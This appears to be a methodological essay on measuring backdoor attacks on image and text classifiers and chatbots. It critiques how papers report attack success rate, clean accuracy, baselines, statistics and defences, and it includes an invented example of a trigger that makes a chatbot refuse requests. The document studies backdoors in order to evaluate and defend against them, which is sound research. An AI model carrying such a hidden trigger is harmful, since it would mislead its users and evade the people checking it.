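Two papers can report an ASR of 90% and a clean accuracy drop of half a point even though one attack is much stronger than the other. One group may have counted images that the other left out, used a more visible trigger, or compared its model with a weaker baseline. Readers have to look for these differences in the description of the experiment.

### Which images count

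The 90% ASR in the running example leaves out the 1,000 stamped frogs. If the tester counts them too, and the model labels all of them "frog", the rate becomes 91%, which hardly matters. But the clean classifier's rate goes from about 0.6% to 10%. In general,

$$\text{reported rate}=\pi h+(1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of test images that belong to the target class and $h$ is the share of those that the model labels correctly. The error is largest when the attack is weak or there are few classes. With two equally common classes and $h$ near 1, a reported rate of 80% means an ASR of only 60%, and an attack that does nothing scores about 50%.

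Pang and colleagues define attack success rate as successful trials divided by total trials and don't say whether they exclude images from the target class. Their results suggest that they include them. One of their attacks, ESB, adds a module that overrides the network's prediction when it detects the trigger, but the module can't detect a faint trigger. With a faint patch, ESB's success rate was 10.3% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.98% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. These rates are almost exactly the target class's share of the images in each dataset. If they had excluded the target class, a failed attack should have scored about 0.5% and 0.3%.

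The same floor of about 10% appears in their tests of defences. After adversarial retraining, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it, seven of the eight attacks still had rates between 9.9% and 10.5%. Probably almost none of these attempts succeeded, and the remaining 10% may come from counting images that already belong to the target class. ESB doesn't fit this explanation, since its rate fell by the full 100 points. If the other rates include the target class, the 72.4% for BadNets corresponds to an ASR of about 69%.

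Some experiments measure attack success on images from only one source class. Jha and colleagues, for example, measured how often models classified trucks as deer. Such a rate can't substitute for the rate over all classes, because some pairs of classes are much easier to confuse than others.

### What the clean model does with the trigger

A trigger can also fool a model that has no backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, tested clean and backdoored networks on the same triggered images. Their triggers are patterns computed to push images of one class towards another, so some effect on a clean network is to be expected. Two of their CIFAR-10 results look about equally strong until one adds the clean network's rate:

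| Network and classes | Rate in backdoored network | Rate in clean network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, cars to trucks | 95% | 91% | 4 |
| ResNet-18, ships to trucks | 93% | 33% | 60 |

For the cars, the 95% confidence intervals are ±6 points for the clean rate and ±4 points for the backdoored rate, so the backdoor may not have raised the rate at all. For the ships, the backdoor clearly accounts for most of the attack's success.

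A plain patch in the corner rarely triggers a clean model. Pang and colleagues report that a single pixel was often enough to trigger a backdoored network but not a clean one. The trigger's success rate on a clean model matters most when the attacker has optimised the trigger or when the trigger changes the whole input.

### The missing or borrowed baseline

A drop in clean accuracy between two models can have causes other than the backdoor. In the 2022 *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 72.33% to 69.22%, with 0.1% of the training images poisoned. They took the 72.33% from a public leaderboard. That model may have been trained for longer or with better settings, so the backdoor may not account for the whole 3.1-point drop.

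A different baseline could have removed the drop. Schneider and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 had 68.49% accuracy, slightly less than Wu and colleagues' backdoored network. The two architectures are similar but not identical, so this doesn't prove that the backdoor was harmless, but it does show that the choice of baseline can matter more than the effect being studied. For their vision transformer, Wu and colleagues trained a clean model with the same settings, as the comparison requires, and it reached 96.56% on CIFAR-10.

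A poor baseline can also make a damaged model look normal. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor a ResNet-18, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 86.8% to 78.3%. Pang and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 had 95.4%. A user who expected 93% accuracy would have rejected even Choudhary and colleagues' clean model.

Descriptions of clean accuracy can understate the loss, so the numbers should be reported too. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their attack preserves clean performance, though the ResNet-18 lost 8.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Eggen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible in their abstract. That is fair for most of their vision transformers, but one ResNet-18 fell from 93% to 84% on PathMNIST, a set of images of human tissue.

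Abbreviations cause simpler mistakes. Choudhary and colleagues use BA for "backdoor accuracy", the share of clean images that the backdoored model classifies correctly. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) uses BA for "benign accuracy", which is the same quantity. A reader who knows neither definition could easily mistake "backdoor accuracy" for the attack success rate and read a BA of 97% as a nearly perfect attack. CA can also mislead, because Choudhary and colleagues use it for the accuracy of the clean baseline. Pang and colleagues use CAD for both the accuracy lost to an attack and the accuracy then lost to a defence.

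### Damage that an average hides

The backdoored classifier in the running example makes 80 more mistakes than the clean one, which lowers its accuracy by 0.8 points. If all 80 are on real frogs, accuracy on frogs falls by 8 points. With $K$ equally common classes, an average drop of $d$ can come from a drop of $Kd$ in one class, or more if other classes have improved. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so a model that starts misclassifying every image of one class could lose at most 0.1 points overall.

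Gu and colleagues' backdoor with a bomb trigger lowered a road-sign detector's average clean accuracy by 2.9 points, but lowered its clean accuracy on the target class by 12 points. Two attacks with the same average drop may therefore differ in how much harm they do and how easily a user would notice them.

Accuracy by class is noisier than overall accuracy because each class has fewer images. With 1,000 images per class and an accuracy near 84%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.6 points if the samples are independent. An evaluator who compares ten classes and reports the worst one will often find a drop of three points by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 12 points.

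Accuracy by class can still hide the changes in individual predictions that Zhang and colleagues found in their fine-tuned networks. A user whose photographs resemble the newly misclassified ones has a worse model even if accuracy is unchanged, so a comparison should count newly wrong and newly right predictions separately.

### How much could be chance

Pu and colleagues tested their split-learning attack on 10,000 images per dataset. For ResNet50 on MNIST, accuracy went up from 99.20% to 99.26% after the attack. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it went down from 83.80% to 82.62%. If each accuracy came from its own random sample of $n$ images, the standard error of the difference would be

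$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies.

| | ResNet50, MNIST | VGG16, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | +0.06 | −1.18 |
| Change in number of errors | 80 to 74 | 1,620 to 1,738 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Change divided by standard error | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The rise on MNIST is well within chance, and rounding may explain part of it. All nine baselines in the paper end in a zero, so Pu and colleagues probably rounded them to one decimal place. If so, a baseline reported as 99.20% could be anything from 99.15% to 99.25%.

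The fall on CIFAR-10 is harder to attribute to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.2 points. If the nine results are independent, the largest change would be this big by chance about one time in five. But the other two CIFAR-10 networks also lost more than a point, so chance is a poor explanation, although all three were presumably tested on the same images.

The calculation assumes separate samples, whereas researchers normally run both models on the same test set. Most images are then easy for both models or hard for both, and they tell us nothing about the difference. A paired test uses only the images on which the models disagree. If the backdoored model gets $b$ images newly wrong and $c$ newly right, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and

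$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For VGG16, $b-c$ is 118, but the paper doesn't give $b$ and $c$ separately. If $b+c$ were 500, the standard error would be 0.22 points and the fall in accuracy would be more than five standard errors. The formula for independent samples gives a standard error of 0.53 points, which would be right only if $b+c$ were about 2,800, far too many changed images for a lightly altered copy of the same network.

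A paired test can change how significant a drop in accuracy appears. With the anchored network of Zhang and colleagues, about 145 images changed between right and wrong, for a net loss of 31. That drop is one standard error if the results are treated as independent samples, but 2.6 in a paired test. Pairing is less likely to help on MNIST. If ten images were newly right and four newly wrong, the gain of six would still be only 1.6 standard errors.

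A paired test of two particular networks can't show that the attack usually lowers accuracy, because retraining the same network from another random start also changes the result. Pu and colleagues average each figure over the sixth to tenth epochs of implanting the backdoor. This smooths out fluctuations between epochs, but it doesn't replace independent runs, because all five epochs share one starting network.

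Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points across Dey and Islam's three runs of FLIP. If clean and backdoored models both vary that much, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 0.5 points from training alone. A researcher would need about eleven runs of each for a drop of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error. Choudhary and colleagues used ten random seeds, as did Eggen and colleagues, so both groups could reliably detect a loss of half a point but not a tenth of a point.

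Averages over runs can mislead. Wu and colleagues repeated one set of experiments with five seeds and found that most attack success rates (ASRs) hardly varied. The exception was when they used Neural Cleanse to repair models. The ASR fell sharply if its search found the backdoor and stayed high otherwise. If three runs ended at 2% and two at 98%, the mean would be about 40%, which is far from the result of any run, so it is more useful to report how often the defence worked.

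### Why one attack has so many scores

BadNets is the oldest attack in this literature and the usual yardstick for new ones. Pang and colleagues alone report at least seven attack success rates for it on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | ASR of BadNets |
|---|---|
| Faint 3×3 patch | 72.4% |
| Opaque 3×3 patch | 94.5% |
| Patch in the defence experiments, visibility not stated | 93.3% |
| Nine scattered pixels instead of a square | 97.6% |
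| Network trained from scratch instead of retrained | 76.9% |
| Triggered images shuffled into the whole dataset | 59.3% |
| Triggered images given a weight of 0.01 in the loss | 21.6% |

The main stated difference between the 72.4% and 94.5% results is the patch's visibility. One patch was 80% transparent and the other was fully opaque. The table that reports 93.3% doesn't give the patch's transparency, but the patch was probably opaque or nearly so, because ESB works only with such patches and started that experiment at about 100%.

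Clean accuracy also differed. BadNets lowered it by 1.3 points in the experiment with a 72.4% ASR, while in the defence experiments the backdoored network was only 0.1 points below the clean one. A more visible trigger can improve both ASR and clean accuracy, as it did when Wang and colleagues brightened their patch, but this improvement is due to the trigger rather than the method of implanting it.

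The changes also alter how the attacks rank. With the faint patch, Targeted Backdoor, which puts the trigger in a random position, scored 11.5%, far below BadNets at 72.4%. In the defence experiments it scored 96.7%, slightly above BadNets. IMC led with 100% when the nine pixels formed a square, but scored 94.5%, below BadNets, when they were scattered. It is uncertain whether Reflection Backdoor beat BadNets with the faint patch, because the paper gives Reflection Backdoor a rate of 52.1% in one place and 79.2% in others where the settings appear to be the same.

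Papers also use "transparency" in opposite senses. In their text, Pang and colleagues use a higher value for a fainter trigger, although their printed formula would make a higher value more visible. Wu and colleagues call a 30% trigger more obvious than a 10% one. Matching the two papers by this number would therefore compare faint triggers with strong ones.

ASR also depends on how strong the trigger is at test time. Using a blended picture as the trigger, Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on a faint version also responded to stronger ones, but a network trained on a strong version did not respond easily to fainter ones. A tester can therefore report a higher ASR for the same network by strengthening the trigger after training.

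The name of an attack doesn't specify which images the attacker alters. Nguyen and colleagues put the BadNets patch only on images of the target class and left the labels correct. When they patched a random 5% of that class, the ASR on a ResNet-18 was 30.8%. When they instead chose images that were hard to recognise, the ASR was 90.0% at the same rate and 99.3% with 20% of the class. A new attack that beats "BadNets on CIFAR-10" may therefore have beaten a weaker version than an attacker would use.

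### Accuracy budgets

One way to compare attacks is to cap how much clean accuracy each may lose and then compare their attack success rates (ASRs). Pang and colleagues limited the drop to three points by adjusting how long each attack trained. Latent Backdoor and IMC both had an ASR of 100% under this cap, but Latent Backdoor lost 0.5 points and IMC lost 2.8. When they trained the IMC network from scratch instead of altering a clean one, it lost only 0.9. A cap thus rules out attacks that greatly reduce accuracy, but the remaining attacks can still differ in how much they lose. Comparing them at the same drop requires reading their ASRs off curves that plot ASR against lost accuracy.

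Comparisons also have to allow each attack the same loss of accuracy. Pang and colleagues say that one-pixel triggers often work about as well as larger ones, but their one-pixel attacks used an opaque pixel and were allowed to lose five points of accuracy, while the larger triggers they refer to were 80% transparent and were allowed three. The result shows that a single pixel can be enough, but it leaves open whether size matters when everything else is equal.

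For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed throughout instead of fixing the accuracy. They tested eight attacks, each with no defence and with nine defences, across five poisoning rates, four datasets and five network architectures. They report 8,000 combinations, though a few can't be run. They used the settings recommended in each method's original paper or, where it recommended none, searched for values that reproduced its results in one experimental setup.

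They argue that tuning every method for every case would be unfair in practice, since a user has no rule for finding the best values, and that sensitivity to settings is itself a weakness. This argument is reasonable for judging how well a defence would work for an ordinary user. But testing an attack without tuning it may understate the danger, because an attacker who has the model can keep adjusting the settings until the results are good. All 8,000 combinations also used a single random seed, so small gaps in the rankings mean little.

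BackdoorBench reports clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy shows whether a defence restores correct classification, which ASR does not measure. Suppose a defence reduces the "frog" answers among the 9,000 stamped images from 8,100 to 450. The ASR falls from 90% to 5%, but the network may recognise most of the stamped lorries again or call them aeroplanes. Wu and colleagues look for defences whose gain in robust accuracy equals the fall in ASR.

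### Defences face the same comparison

A defence also trades clean accuracy against attack success, only in the other direction. These are results from Pang and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | ASR removed, BadNets (points) | ASR removed, IMC (points) | Clean accuracy lost, BadNets / IMC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging answers over noisy copies of the image | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| Shrinking and enlarging the image | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 / 4.6 |
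| Rebuilding the image with a second network | 6.0 | 16.0 | 11.9 / 11.0 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 82.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Adversarial retraining | 83.2 | 89.7 | 11.1 / 11.4 |

Against BadNets, adversarial retraining lowers attack success by 0.3 points more than pruning with fine-tuning, but it also lowers accuracy by about 11 points more, so there is little reason to use it. Against IMC, it is the only one of the five defenses that works. A user who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rank the two from either column alone. Adversarial retraining also lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor by 11.1 points. Pang and colleagues conclude that repairing a model significantly reduces its accuracy, but in these results that is true of adversarial retraining and not of pruning.

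Researchers usually run a defence until clean accuracy has fallen by a tolerated amount. Eggen and colleagues stopped pruning after a drop of 5%. Wu and colleagues tested two pruning methods with a limit of a 10% relative drop, which would take the running example from 94.2% to 84.8%, well below its user's target of 93%. A backdoor that survives pruning under the stricter limit might not under the looser one, so the two sets of results can't be merged.

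Any limit on lost clean accuracy should apply to attacks as well as defences. Eggen and colleagues allow a defence to lower accuracy by at most five points, because they say heavier pruning would make the model unusable, and they conclude that no defence removed the backdoor within that limit. Their own attack lowered one network's accuracy by nine points, which they describe as minimal. If a loss of more than five points makes a model unusable, the attack failed on that network before any defence was applied.

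A low ASR means little if the defended model no longer works. When Wu and colleagues applied the defence Anti-Backdoor Learning to a vision transformer, it reduced the ASR only for the BadNets attack, and in that case the whole model had degenerated. Results also vary between networks. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on 1% of the training data. On a road-sign dataset, a ResNet-18's ASR fell from 60.8% to 21.9%, while two other architectures kept an ASR of at least 99% on CIFAR-10. An average over these models would make fine-tuning look moderately effective, although it lowered the ASR substantially in one case and hardly at all in the others.

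### Text classification and generated text

Attack success rate and clean accuracy apply to text classifiers as well as image classifiers. Wu and colleagues extended BackdoorBench to BERT, a language model that they trained to classify film reviews, offensive messages and news. They poisoned 5% of the data and tested two attacks that don't rely on special words as triggers. Both had high attack success rates, and a defence that looks for out-of-place words did little against them.

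Such tasks often have only two classes, so a clean model's ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks, as with the protein networks. An attack that rewords a review may also change its meaning or confuse the clean model, which raises that model's apparent attack success rate (ASR) further. An ASR of 30% on such a task should therefore be reported with the clean model's rate.

With generated text there is no fixed list of labels, so the researcher has to decide what counts as the attacker's behaviour. Let $J$ be a test that gives 1 if a response shows that behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The ASR is the average of $J$ over prompts with the trigger, and its average over ordinary prompts is the false activation rate. A complete comparison measures both for a clean and a backdoored model, the same four conditions that Zeng and colleagues used inside a news classifier. Here is an invented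 example for a backdoor that makes a chatbot refuse requests:

| Share of requests refused (invented) | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 6% | 15% |
| Backdoored model | 7% | 90% |

The ASR is 90%, but the clean model already refuses 15% of the prompts with the trigger, perhaps because the phrase looks suspicious. The backdoor itself therefore adds about 75 percentage points. If $J$ is another language model that judges the responses, its mistakes affect all four cells, so someone should check a sample by hand. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single response per prompt is a noisy measure.

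None of these four rates measures clean accuracy in the usual sense. A model that answered every question wrongly in English would score 100% on the language-switching measure that Souly and colleagues call clean accuracy. Testing whether the backdoor has harmed performance on the model's primary task requires comparing the two models on questions with known answers, or having judges compare their responses without knowing which model wrote them.

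### What a comparison has to state

| Information | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which inputs the ASR counts | A failed attack scores about 10% on a ten-class task, as it seems to in the results of Pang and colleagues |
| How often a clean model gives the target output for the same triggered inputs | A reader credits the backdoor with 95% when the clean network of Eggen and colleagues already gave 91% |
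| Accuracy of a clean baseline trained in the same way | A drop of 3.1 points on ImageNet may come from a borrowed baseline |
| Accuracy by class, with counts of newly wrong and newly right predictions | An average drop of 2.9 points conceals a 12-point drop in one class of road sign |
| The trigger's size and visibility in training and testing, the poisoning rate, and how the attacker chose the images | BadNets has an ASR of 72.4% or 94.5% depending on its patch |
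| Number of test inputs and independent training runs | A reader takes a gain of six images on MNIST for a real improvement |
| Accuracy that attacks and defences may lose, in percentage points | An attack may lose nine points while a defence has to stop at five |
| For generated text, the test for the attacker's behaviour and a separate measure of quality | A model with useless answers has a "clean accuracy" of 100% |
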